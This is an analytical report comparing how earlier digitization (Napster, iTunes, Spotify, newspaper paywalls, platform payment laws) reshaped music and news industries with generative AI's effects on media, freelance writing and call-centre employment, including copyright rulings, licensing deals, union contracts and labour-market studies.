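| Napster opens | June 1999 | at its peak in 1999, $14.6bn | | |
| Injunction against Napster | March 2001 | $14.3bn | −2% | −5% |
| iTunes Store opens | April 2003 | $12.6bn | −14% | −20% |
| Supreme Court rules on Grokster | June 2005 | $12.3bn | −15% | −25% |
| Spotify opens in the US | July 2011 | $7.0bn | −52% | −63% |
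| Music Modernization Act | October 2018 | $8.7bn | −40% | −59% |

The courts acted first. Record companies sued Napster in December 1999, and a district judge ordered it to stop distributing their music on July 26, 2000. An appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order during its review. In February 2001 it largely upheld the order in *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc* (2001), agreeing that Napster was liable for its users' copying. It also required the record companies to help identify the infringing songs, according to *Summary of the Ninth Circuit's Decision*, and the district judge issued a narrower injunction in March. When Napster failed to comply fully, the judge ordered it to switch off file transfers until it did. The appeals court upheld that order too (Beezer, 2002, *A&M Records v. Napster*).

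Napster was easy to shut down because it kept a central index of songs. Successors such as Kazaa and Grokster let users' computers find each other directly, so there was no comparable server to switch off (Adermon and Liang, 2010, *Piracy, Music and Movies*). It was also unclear whether a company that only distributed the software was liable. The Ninth Circuit decided that Grokster was not liable, which the Congressional Research Service describes as the record industry's first defeat over file-sharing software. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 9–0 in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (Souter, 2005), holding that anyone who distributes a product with the object of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that results.

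Grokster closed a few months later, but by then BitTorrent, a faster way to share large files, was four years old. Revenue fell by 16 percent in the two years after the ruling. Record companies also sued thousands of individual users. A court ordered one user, Jammie Thomas-Rasset, to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs (Vázquez).

Licensing took longer than the first lawsuit. In December 2001 record companies opened two subscription services, MusicNet and Pressplay, but each lacked some of the largest companies' music and few people subscribed. Apple's iTunes Store had songs from all the major companies and sold them individually for 99 cents each, but downloads made up only 1.5 percent of recorded music revenue in 2004. By 2007 Americans were spending $1.2 billion a year on downloaded songs and albums, about a third of the drop in annual CD sales since 2003.

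Spotify opened in Sweden in October 2008 and took almost three more years to get licences for a US launch. American subscription services had only 1.8 million users in 2011. Ingram (2017) reported that streaming then grew from 9 to 51 percent of US recorded-music revenue in five years. Total revenue did not reach its low point until 2015.

Legislation came last. The Music Modernization Act of 2018 gave streaming services a single licence to reproduce songwriters' work and set up a body to collect the royalties. Streaming already brought in 75 percent of revenue that year, and revenue had been growing since 2016, so the act cannot have started the recovery. It made paying songwriters easier in a market that already existed.

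### Did enforcement slow the decline?

A simple look at US music revenue gives little sign that shutting down Napster helped. Revenue fell by 2 percent in 2000, 4 percent in 2001 and 8 percent in 2002, the first full year after the service closed. The lawsuits against individual users, which began in September 2003, may have done more. Revenue rose by 4 percent in 2004, its only increase between 1999 and 2011. CD sales grew by $214 million that year, but sales of music videos grew by nearly as much and iTunes was in its first full year, so the lawsuits were at most one cause.

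A better test comes from Sweden, where a law that took effect on April 1, 2009 let copyright holders ask a court to make an internet provider identify a suspected file sharer. Adermon and Liang compared music sales and internet traffic in Sweden with those in Norway and Finland, which made no such change. They used total traffic as a proxy for piracy because the law gave people no reason to reduce their other internet use.

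Internet traffic in Sweden dropped by 40 percent overnight. Over the first six months, traffic was 18 percent lower than a comparison with Norway and Finland would predict, while physical music sales were 27 percent higher and digital sales 48 percent higher. The published version, *Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014), estimates that traffic fell by 16 percent and total music sales rose by 36 percent.

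The effect then almost disappeared, and by the end of 2009 traffic was back to its earlier level. Several internet providers had announced they would destroy the records that linked customers to their online activity, and in the first cases under the law, appeals kept anyone from having to hand over a name. Adermon and Liang suggest that people realised they were unlikely to be caught.

The estimate has weaknesses. Only one country changed its law, and the operators of The Pirate Bay, a Swedish file-sharing site, were convicted in the same month. The study therefore measures the combined effect of the law and a famous trial. Spotify was also spreading in Sweden at the time, which could have reduced piracy and raised digital sales by itself. That may be why the 2010 version found that the gain in digital sales outlasted the others. But Spotify's growth does not easily explain why traffic fell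 suddenly on April 1, or why the fall reversed.

Adermon and Liang also calculated that physical sales would have been 72 percent higher without any piracy, enough to account for 43 percent of the decline from 2000 to 2008. This estimate is much less secure than the six-month result because their figures imply that the law cut piracy by only a little under 40 percent, and the estimate assumes that the remaining piracy displaced sales at the same rate. The people who stopped when the law changed may have been the ones most willing to pay.

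Under France's HADOPI law, named after the agency that ran it, suspected file sharers received warnings, and repeat offenders faced penalties that included losing their internet connection. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* reports that as French consumers became aware of the law, iTunes sales rose by 22 to 25 percent relative to other European countries. Sales rose most in the most heavily pirated genres, as one would expect if the law caused the increase. But the study covers only iTunes, and in a market where downloads are a fifth of sales, a 25 percent rise in downloads adds 5 percent to the total.

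Enforcement could therefore have slowed the decline considerably if it had kept working. US revenue fell by about 7 percent a year after inflation in the early 2000s, so a lasting 36 percent rise in sales would have undone about four years of losses, but the Swedish gain lasted only about six months. Copyright probably mattered more for who earned money from the new services. Apple and Spotify could not launch legally without licences, so record companies could demand a share of the revenue. Newspapers had no similar power over Craigslist or Google's advertising business.

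### Newspapers: free websites, paywalls and new owners

Most US newspapers put their articles online for free in the mid-1990s. Their advertising revenue was still growing, and publishers expected online readers to attract more of it. The Wall Street Journal charged almost from the start, but few others followed. The New York Times began charging for its columnists online in 2005 and stopped two years later, when advertising to a larger free audience looked more profitable. In March 2011 it introduced its present kind of paywall, which lets people read some articles before subscribing.

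The table gives US newspapers' revenue from advertisers and readers, and their employment, in the last full year before some of the main changes.

| Event | Date | Revenue after inflation, change since 2000 | Change in jobs since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribune Company files for bankruptcy | December 2008 | −22% | −21% |
| New York Times paywall | March 2011 | −52% | −42% |
| Philadelphia Inquirer's owner gives it to a non-profit | January 2016 | −62% | −56% |
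| McClatchy files for bankruptcy | February 2020 | −73% | −68% |

The paywall worked for the New York Times, which now employs far more journalists than it did in 2011, but paywalls worked much less well for the newspaper industry as a whole, whose revenue from readers has not kept up with inflation. The Times can sell subscriptions worldwide, while a local paper can sell them only to people who care about one town, many of whom were already cancelling print.

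Newspaper companies used bankruptcy to deal with debt. Tribune, which owned the Chicago Tribune and the Los Angeles Times, filed a year after a buyout that left it with about $13 billion of debt, and its papers kept publishing throughout. Creditors and investment funds ended up owning many large chains. Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund known for deep cuts, bought Tribune's newspapers in 2021. Some papers found richer or more patient owners, but that did not guarantee jobs either. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought the Washington Post in 2013 and expanded its newsroom for several years before the layoffs of early 2026.

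Non-profit newsrooms appeared before paywalls became common. ProPublica, which does investigative reporting, began publishing in 2008, and the Texas Tribune in 2009. They depend largely on donations. New local news sites together are still small compared with the losses at newspapers.

### Did payments from Google and Facebook reach newsrooms?

Australia passed its News Media Bargaining Code in February 2021, nearly twenty years after Google News launched. The law lets the government designate a technology company, which must then negotiate payments with news publishers. If they cannot agree, an arbitrator chooses one side's final offer. The threat of designation alone led Google and Facebook to sign more than 30 deals. Rod Sims, who ran Australia's competition regulator at the time, has estimated the payments at more than A$200 million a year.

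Some of this money did pay for journalists. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation, the public broadcaster, used its share to create more than 50 regional reporting jobs. But the deals are confidential and publishers could spend the money as they liked, so nobody can calculate the total effect on employment. If a journalist costs A$150,000 a year, A$200 million would pay for at most about 1,300, and only if publishers spent all of it on journalists they would not otherwise have employed.

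The jobs also depended on the payments continuing. Facebook's owner, Meta, announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals. In June the publisher and broadcaster Nine said it would cut about 200 jobs, and cited the lost Meta money and weak advertising among its reasons.

Canada tied its payments more closely to employment. Under a law of June 2023, Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News organisations share this money largely according to how much journalists' work they pay for, so a publisher that cuts reporters loses some of its payment. Meta avoided paying by blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, so publishers there lost readers as well as money. A similar bill introduced in the US Congress in 2021 failed to pass.

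### Are institutions moving faster with AI?

The main legal question about AI is whether a company may train a model on copyrighted work without permission. US law allows some copying as "fair use", depending partly on whether the copier makes something new and whether the copying harms the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled on generative AI in June 2025. William Alsup found that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had not broken the law by training on books but had broken it by acquiring millions of them from pirate websites. Two days later Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not produced enough evidence of harm to their sales. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

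In July 2026, a judge gave final approval to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of the piracy claims, about two years after three authors sued. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and that authors or publishers had claimed 91 percent of them. An AI company could avoid this kind of claim by buying its books legally, so the settlement does not set a price for training on books.

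The first appeals-court ruling on AI training took much longer. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020 for copying headnotes, the summaries of legal points in its Westlaw database, to train a competing search tool. The Third Circuit decided for Thomson Reuters on September 29, 2026. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Ross had shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, and that its tool was not generative AI. The court's description of the dispute, quoted in Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*, suggests that the judges did not mean to settle the question for chatbots. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court was wrong to treat the headnotes as protected by copyright.

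AI companies have begun to license music, but some lawsuits continue. In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno, whose software generates songs from written descriptions. Warner settled in November 2025. On September 9, 2026 Suno released new models developed with Warner and two other music companies, BMG and Believe, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Suno has also limited how many songs subscribers can download each month. Universal and Sony are still suing, and in July a Munich court ruled against Suno in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. Universal has licensed music to another AI company, ElevenLabs. Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, describes such deals as a way to turn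 AI companies from defendants into paying customers.

| | File sharing: months after Napster opened | Generative AI: months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| First ruling by a trial judge | 13 | 31 |
| First ruling by an appeals court | 20 | 46, on a tool that was not generative AI |
| Popular product licensed by at least one major record company | 46 | 45 |

On these dates, the courts have been slower than they were with Napster, and licensing has taken about as long. The licensing comparison depends on the starting date, because Suno's licensed models came only 33 months after it opened to the public in December 2023. But iTunes opened with music from every major record company, while Suno has music from only one of the three that remain.

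News publishers reached licensing deals much sooner this time. OpenAI signed its first deal with a large news organisation, the Associated Press, in July 2023, eight months after releasing ChatGPT. In May 2024 it agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, a reported $250 million or more over five years.

The clearest difference is that AI licences have come before any fall in music revenue. When iTunes opened, US music revenue had already fallen by a fifth after inflation. Worldwide music revenue was still growing in 2025, when Warner settled with Suno. Record companies are therefore negotiating from a stronger position, and they can learn from Napster.

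They can also enforce some terms that were useless against file sharing. Suno runs its models on its own computers, and Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that the company agreed in the Warner settlement to retire all its earlier models. No settlement with Grokster could have removed the software and songs already on people's computers. The same problem would return if listeners moved to AI models they can download and run themselves.

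### Copyright owners and employees

Copyright protects the owner of a work, who is often not the person who made it. Under US law, an employer normally owns what its employees write or record as part of their jobs. A newspaper can therefore license twenty years of articles to an AI company without paying its reporters, unless their contracts require it. The money may keep the newspaper in business, but the publisher can also spend it on debt, dividends or software.

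Performers with record contracts have a stronger claim, because they usually earn a percentage of sales. Payments to artists at the three largest record companies rose from 31.0 percent of revenue in 2016 to 35.5 percent in 2024, according to IFPI, with nearly all of the rise coming by 2019. Licences for AI music can also give artists some control. KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* reports that users can generate songs inspired by the music of artists who have agreed to take part.

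Record shops lost far more jobs than record companies did, but neither the win against Napster nor Spotify's licences entitled shop workers to compensation. Streaming helped the owners of old recordings because it let them sell music without shops.

Most service workers are in the same position as the shop staff. A call-centre agent may have spent years learning how to calm angry customers, but copyright does not cover skills or methods, and the employer usually controls the call recordings. If the employer uses them to train software that answers customers, the agent cannot refuse a licence or collect a royalty. The same is true of an office worker whose emails and spreadsheets are used to train an AI system to do the job. Even if a court ruled that all AI training requires permission, these workers would be no better protected, because the employer could give that permission.

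### Union agreements on AI

Unions can bargain over the job itself. The best-known agreements ended two Hollywood strikes in 2023. The Writers Guild contract barred studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, and studios had to tell writers if any material given to them was AI-generated. The contract also set a minimum number of writers for many television series, which limits how far a studio can cut its writing staff, whatever technology it uses. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get a performer's consent and pay them before creating or using a digital copy of them.

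These agreements came within about a year of ChatGPT's release, well before the first court rulings on generative AI. But they regulate how studios use AI on a production and cannot make studios produce more. A minimum number of writers on a series, for example, does not protect their jobs if the studio cancels it. US film and television employment has fallen by more than 100,000, nearly a third, in four years, according to Politano, who also blames streaming, competition from social media and the move of production abroad. The writers also failed to win a ban on training AI on their scripts, and the contract only preserved the union's right to argue that such training is illegal.

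Later disputes have been slower. Video-game performers went on strike over AI in July 2024 and did not approve a new contract until July 2025. The union contract at the news company Politico requires management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI that significantly affects members' work. In late 2025, an arbitrator found that Politico had broken this rule with two AI products, one of which it had used more than a year earlier, during the 2024 election campaign.

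Some contracts outside the media deal directly with job loss. In 2023, Las Vegas hotel workers won severance pay of $2,000 for each year worked if technology eliminates their jobs. Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts won limits on automated port equipment in a six-year contract they approved in February 2025. The dockworkers could close major ports by striking, and few office or call-centre workers have that much bargaining power.

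Only about 6 percent of US private-sector employees belong to a union. Employers can usually introduce AI without negotiating with the rest. Even a union contract that protects current staff from layoffs may let the employer shrink its workforce by not replacing people who leave.

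## Media and creative jobs since ChatGPT

Generative AI reached newspapers and the music business while they were still adjusting to the internet. Media is the closest comparison with the earlier effects of digitization because the same industries are facing a second technology. But AI's effect is hard to isolate because the causes of the earlier decline persist.

US creative industries lost more than 200,000 jobs in the four years to September 2026, according to Politano. He finds comparable losses only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008, but this time there was no general recession. Film and television lost more than 100,000 jobs, nearly a third of their total, and in the summer of 2026 they employed fewer people than at any time since the 2008 recession. Written publishing lost more than 70,000 jobs. Broadcasting, streaming and graphic design, which had been fairly stable, also shrank,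 while in-person entertainment kept growing. The creative industries lost about 50,000 jobs in the final year, close to the average for the four years, although Politano sees faster losses in the most recent months.

### Other explanations for the losses

Politano also names three causes unrelated to AI: mergers in Hollywood, production moving abroad, and audiences leaving traditional media for social media creators. He considers the contrast between shrinking digital industries and growing in-person entertainment perhaps the clearest evidence of AI's influence, but these other causes would produce the same contrast. A studio can film a series in Hungary, but a concert in Chicago needs local staff, and people who watch YouTube instead of television can still attend it.

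In film and television, the timing also makes it very unlikely that AI started the job losses, though it may have contributed to the more recent cuts. The losses began in 2022, but OpenAI did not release its video generator, Sora, to the public until December 2024. Production was also unusually high when the losses began. The television network FX counted a record of about 600 scripted series in the US in 2022, and 516 in 2023, when writers and actors were on strike for months.

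Much of the loss in publishing looks like a continuation of the long decline in newspapers. Newspapers lost about 7,600 jobs a year between 2020 and 2025, which would account for roughly 30,000 of the 70,000 publishing jobs lost over four years. Magazines had also been shrinking for decades. The downturn in graphic design is more suggestive of AI displacement, because image generators do some of the same work and the occupation had no comparable decline before.

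Companies have reasons to keep quiet about replacing people with AI. Politano mentions the risk of a public backlash and, more important financially, of losing copyright protection for what they produce. Media companies therefore probably acknowledge fewer layoffs due to AI than they make.

### Media compared with other industries

In *AI Skill Demand and Employment Stratification in Copyright-Intensive Information Industries*, Palmedo, Lutes and Safner (2026) of the US Copyright Office tested whether media employment had diverged from employment in the rest of the economy. They compared three industries (film and sound recording, publishing, and broadcasting and content provision) with all others, using payroll records from 2018 through 2024 for every state except Alaska. They counted people who held a job for a full quarter.

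Between the last quarters of 2022 and 2024, employment fell by an average of 6.0 percent in the three industries and rose by 3.9 percent elsewhere. The researchers estimated the difference using the same kind of comparison that isolated Craigslist's effect on newspapers. They found that after 2022, each of the three industries had on average 1,432 fewer workers per state than if it had followed the other industries. That would come to about 210,000 workers across 49 states, but the figure includes jobs that were never added as well as jobs that disappeared.

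The comparison gives good evidence that media employment fell behind after 2022, but much weaker evidence about why, because it treats everything that happened to these industries after 2022 as a single event. The pandemic had hit film production especially hard, so part of the divergence could reflect an unusual recovery. A test for different trends before 2023 was also close to statistically significant (p = 0.089). Dropping New York and California for the second and third quarters of 2023 did not materially change the result, which suggests that the strikes were not the main cause. But the actors' strike lasted into November, and cancelled productions can reduce employment long after a strike ends.

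The categories are also broad. Publishing includes software publishers, which may explain why the average decline is much smaller than the one Politano reports for film and television. Payroll records leave out freelancers, who do much of the work that AI can most easily replace.

The same study found that in places where employers advertised more jobs requiring AI skills, fewer people aged 22 to 24 worked in these industries. Each extra advertisement was associated with 4.6 fewer young workers after 2022, but the figure was already 3.7 before then, so most of this pattern predates ChatGPT.

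Some studies compare artists whose work AI can do with artists whose work it cannot. An article from the Association for Cultural Economics International describes a study that ranks artistic occupations by the share of their tasks that a language model could perform or assist with. The study includes self-employed artists because it uses household surveys as well as payroll data. Gallup reports exposure scores of around 0.54 for animators and special effects artists, 0.18 for actors and 0.04 for dancers, and finds no large negative effects on jobs. Palmedo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Makridis that found no fall in earnings among artists overall but lower employment among those most exposed to AI. These results are compatible, because losses in a few occupations can be too small to show up across all artists.

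Makridis is fairly optimistic. *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) describes his comparison of AI with the MP3, which sharply reduced CD sales before artists adapted through concerts and streaming. The comparison is right about artists as a group, since the number of US musicians grew while CD sales fell. But it leaves out record-shop workers, who could not turn to concerts for work.

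### Freelance writing, illustration and translation

Freelance markets respond faster than payrolls because a client who no longer needs a writer can stop posting jobs, with no notice period, severance payment or union contract. These markets also produce detailed data, since websites such as Upwork record every job that clients advertise.

The first studies found large effects within months. Demirci and colleagues compared advertisements for work that AI could easily do with advertisements for more manual work, using data through July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that they found a 21 percent relative fall in advertisements for writing and coding jobs, and a 17 percent fall for image creation after image generators appeared. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review, gives a 30 percent fall for writing alone.

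Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed individual freelancers and found a much smaller effect. After ChatGPT's release, those in exposed writing-related occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less. The results differ partly because each team measured something different. When advertisements for one kind of work decline, freelancers can bid for another kind, and some leave the site, which leaves more work for the others. According to *From Producing to Validating* (2026), top-rated freelancers did no better than the rest and may have done worse, so AI was not simply replacing the weakest writers.

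Translation followed a similar pattern. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for writing, translation and other work that AI can replace fell by 20 to 50 percent relative to its earlier trend, and that it fell most for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Another study covered by *AI and jobs* found that the number of active freelancers in writing and translation fell more slowly than the number of jobs, so the remaining freelancers faced more competition. Free machine translation had been available online since the late 1990s, so translators, like newspapers, were already under pressure from an older technology.

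The most recent evidence comes from OpenAI and Upwork. Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, found that advertisements for content writing, such as blog posts and product descriptions, fell more than twice as fast as Upwork advertisements overall between the first halves of 2023 and 2025. The decline continued the following year. This table uses their figures for each category's share of all advertisements.

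| Type of work | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 0.51% | 0.41% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |

Content writing's share of advertisements fell much further than graphic design's. Advertisements for mobile app development grew quickly that year, which could have lowered both shares, but this growth should have lowered them by the same proportion, so it cannot explain the difference.

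Chin and colleagues also tested whether people were using ChatGPT for the kinds of work whose share of Upwork advertisements had fallen. They divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork advertisements in early 2023. They expected categories with a high ratio to lose share on Upwork and those with a low ratio to gain it, and 43 of the 63 categories did so. Another 14 lost share despite a low ratio, and six gained share despite a high one.

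This is a correlation, and clients may have had other reasons to advertise less. Random error in the 2023 shares would tend to hide the pattern, so the true relationship may be somewhat stronger than it appears in the data. An error that made a category's 2023 share too low would make both its ratio and its later growth look too high.

Freelance writing has declined much faster than newspaper employment did. From January 2001, newspapers took more than seven years to lose a fifth of their jobs, while freelance advertisements for writing and coding fell by a fifth, relative to those for manual work, in eight months. Part of the difference is that advertisements count only new work, whereas employment also includes people hired in earlier years. A newspaper that stopped hiring in 2001 would have eliminated its job advertisements immediately, but its staff would have shrunk only as people left.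 Freelancers, though, depend on new jobs for most of their income, so they soon earn less when new work declines.

### AI answers in search results

Many people reach publishers' websites through Google. In May 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, summaries that appear above the usual search results and often answer the question without a click. If fewer people click through, publishers have fewer readers to show advertisements to and fewer chances to sell subscriptions. The lost revenue could then reduce media jobs, as it did when Craigslist took classified advertising from newspapers.

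Early evidence came from the Pew Research Center, which found that only 8 percent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on a traditional link, half the rate among those who did not see one (Fortune, 2025). Part of that gap could arise because Google shows summaries for simple questions, where people might not have clicked on a link anyway.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a browser extension that randomly gave people either normal Google results or results without AI Overviews. PPC Land reports that all 1,065 participants used desktop computers. When an Overview appeared, clicks on unpaid links fell by 39.8 percent, and searches that ended without a click rose by 34.5 percent. Clicks on sponsored results did not change. The Overviews did not make users any happier with the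 results, according to Agarwal and Sen in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*.

The 39.8 percent fall applies only to searches with an Overview, so a publisher's total loss is smaller. Suppose a website gets half its visits from Google, and 30 percent of those come from searches that now show an Overview. A 40 percent fall in clicks on those searches would reduce the site's total visits by 6 percent. Reference sites may lose more, because a summary can answer the kind of question their articles do. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that the summaries cut traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent, and calculates that this would mean 1.2 billion fewer visits from search in a year.

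News sites have lost traffic too. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studied the websites of 30 large newspaper publishers. Before May 2024, the number of people going directly to the sites declined moderately and traffic from search was stable. Afterwards, both fell. Google also changed how it ranks websites in August 2024, so AI Overviews may not have caused all of the drop in search traffic.

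About three-quarters of these publishers tried to block AI companies from collecting their articles. Within six weeks, traffic to those publishers fell by about 7 percent compared with publishers that had not blocked the companies, possibly because chatbots mentioned them less often. The estimate becomes statistically insignificant after about 20 weeks, so the lasting effect is uncertain, but blocking evidently did not bring readers back.

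The effect on jobs is not yet visible. Zhao and Berman found no sudden drop in advertisements for editorial jobs, and the editorial share of publishers' advertisements rose. This is only weak reassurance, because that share can rise even when a publisher cuts every department. Newspaper employment fell at about the same rate in 2025 as in 2024, when AI Overviews were new. Editor & Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) reports that local publishers' online audiences are now also shrinking dramatically.

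One reason for the small effect so far is that newspapers no longer depend mainly on web advertising. Pew estimates that digital advertising brought in about 22 percent of their revenue from advertisers and readers in 2022. If digital advertising revenue falls in proportion to traffic, a newspaper that loses 10 percent of its visits would at first lose only about 2 percent of its revenue. Subscriptions would suffer later, since some new subscribers find newspapers through search. In the earlier decline, employment lagged revenue by three to four years, so most of any job losses from AI search may still be to come.

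### AI-generated music

Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in early 2025 and 75,000 a day by April 2026, or 44 percent of new uploads, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). Wendel (2026), writing for the company in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports nearly 90,000 a day by October. At that rate, Deezer receives about as many AI tracks in eleven days as Spotify added songs in all of 2017.

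Few people listen to AI-generated tracks. They account for between 1 and 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company found that up to 85 percent of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated play counts to collect royalties. At 85 percent, genuine listening would be between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all streams. Apple Music's figures are similar. AppleInsider quotes Oliver Schusser, who runs the service, as saying that more than a third of the tracks it receives are entirely AI-generated but account for less than 0.5 percent of listening.

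Poor sound quality does not seem to be the reason. In a survey that Deezer commissioned in 2025, 97 percent of people could not tell AI songs from human ones. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations and that Spotify plans to do the same with AI artists. It also notes that fans become attached to artists as well as songs. Some AI music still reaches listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists, though one track is an easy threshold to meet.

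So far, AI songs have taken very little money from musicians on streaming services. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that most services divide royalties according to each artist's share of all streams, so every AI stream slightly reduces what everyone else earns. On Deezer, the loss would be at most 3 percent even if the company paid for every AI stream, and it does not pay for those it identifies as fraudulent. File sharing did far more damage because it gave people free copies of songs they already wanted, while AI generators mostly add songs that nobody was looking for.

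AI could put nearly 25 percent of music creators' revenue at risk by 2028, according to a study for CISAC, which represents organisations that collect royalties. Unless listening habits change quickly, most of a loss that large would have to come from outside streaming. For example, companies could use AI tracks instead of commissioning music for advertisements, games and videos, and those lost commissions would not appear in streaming data.

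### How the pace compares with the earlier declines

| | Period | Change | Halving time at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing's share of Upwork advertisements | 2025–26 | −31% | under 2 years |
| Record-shop jobs, EMSI estimate | 2001–10 | −64% | 6 years |
| US film and television jobs | 2022–26 | nearly −33% | about 7 years |
| Newspaper jobs | 2016–25 | −55% | 8 years |
| Newspaper jobs | 2001–14 | −50% | 13 years |
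| Film, publishing and broadcasting jobs (Palmedo and colleagues) | 2022–24 | −6% | 22 years |

Only freelance writing is clearly declining faster than anything seen in the digitization of music and newspapers, and it also has the strongest evidence that AI is a cause. The drop began within months of ChatGPT's release and was concentrated in work that people now do with ChatGPT.

Film and television are losing jobs about as fast as record shops did, but mostly for reasons that predate usable AI video. Newspaper employment is falling at roughly the pace of the past decade, and AI search has not yet measurably changed that pace. Among employees in these industries, job losses since 2022 look mainly like a continuation of older declines. AI may have added to these losses, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

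## Call centres and entry-level office work since ChatGPT

Media employment was already falling before generative AI arrived, which makes AI's effect hard to isolate. The effect should be easier to see in call centres because their worldwide employment had grown for more than a decade. Answering customers' questions is also close to what a chatbot does. If AI reduces these jobs, it should do so mostly through the substitution channel, in which companies serve the same customers with fewer employees. The same applies to much junior office work, such as bookkeeping, drafting documents and writing routine code.

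### Call-centre employment worldwide

Global call-centre employment peaked in December 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT's release, and has since fallen by 5.3 percent, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 report by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Employment was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, but in none of the previous 62. The year-on-year decline was steepest in the latest quarter.

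The decline began in high-income countries as AI chatbots spread. Revelio Labs also compares call centres in middle-income countries with other office and administrative work there. The two moved together until ChatGPT's release, but call centres have since stalled or shrunk while other white-collar work has kept growing, so a general slowdown in those countries is an unlikely explanation. But the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes specific to call centres, such as companies moving calls between countries.

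TP, a large call-centre operator formerly called Teleperformance, aims to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost cuts. The head of TaskUs has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. Pay is most of that cost, so savings that large would require far deeper job cuts than the 5.3 percent so far. However, this is one executive's estimate, not a plan to cut jobs.

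Few former call-centre workers in middle-income countries move up. Of those who change jobs, 10.8 percent go into technical support, software or similar work, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half take other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These figures include people who would have left anyway and leave out people who found no new job, so they are only a rough guide to what happens to displaced workers.

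### Growth in the Philippines

In the Philippines, one of the main destinations for outsourced calls, employment in contact centres and business process firms grew by roughly 60,000 workers in 2025 to 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Ayeng (2026), in *AI remains helpful to contact centers*, reports the same total from the Customer Xperience Association of the Philippines, the industry's trade body, and puts growth at 4 percent.

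Both sets of figures could be right, because one country can gain jobs while the world loses them, and the Philippine total includes back-office work as well as call-centre work. The sources also differ. Revelio Labs relies heavily on online professional profiles, which may cover some countries better than others, while the Philippine figures come from a trade body with an interest in reporting growth.

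The wider Philippine outsourcing and IT industry has lowered its expectations for job growth. It employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and had planned to employ 2.5 million by 2028, which would require growth of 9.6 percent a year. Its new best case for 2028 is 2.14 million, or growth of about 4 percent a year, close to the 3.7 percent it achieved in 2025. J.C. Punongbayan, the economist who wrote the Straits Times article, sees this partly as a correction of an ambitious target. He also points to US proposals to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad, which could lead clients to postpone expanding there regardless of what AI can do.

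### Offshoring, productivity and demand

Offshoring makes national employment figures hard to interpret. If an American company moves 100 call-centre jobs to Manila, US employment falls without any automation, but the world total stays the same. A global decline is therefore better evidence of AI displacement than a decline in one rich country. But if online profiles cover American workers better than Filipino ones, offshoring would look like a global loss of jobs.

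AI may also encourage offshoring. Fortune (2026) describes earlier research in which automatic translation of eBay listings increased exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that something similar may now be happening with labour, because language is less of a barrier. A call-centre worker in Ohio could lose a job to a person abroad who uses AI, which would count as displacement in Ohio but not worldwide.

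The effect on total employment depends on how many more calls companies handle as the cost of each one falls. In a study cited in the Straits Times article, customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues an hour, and the least experienced agents improved the most. At that rate, a company would need 13 percent fewer agents to resolve the same number of issues, and would have to resolve 15 percent more issues to keep all its agents.

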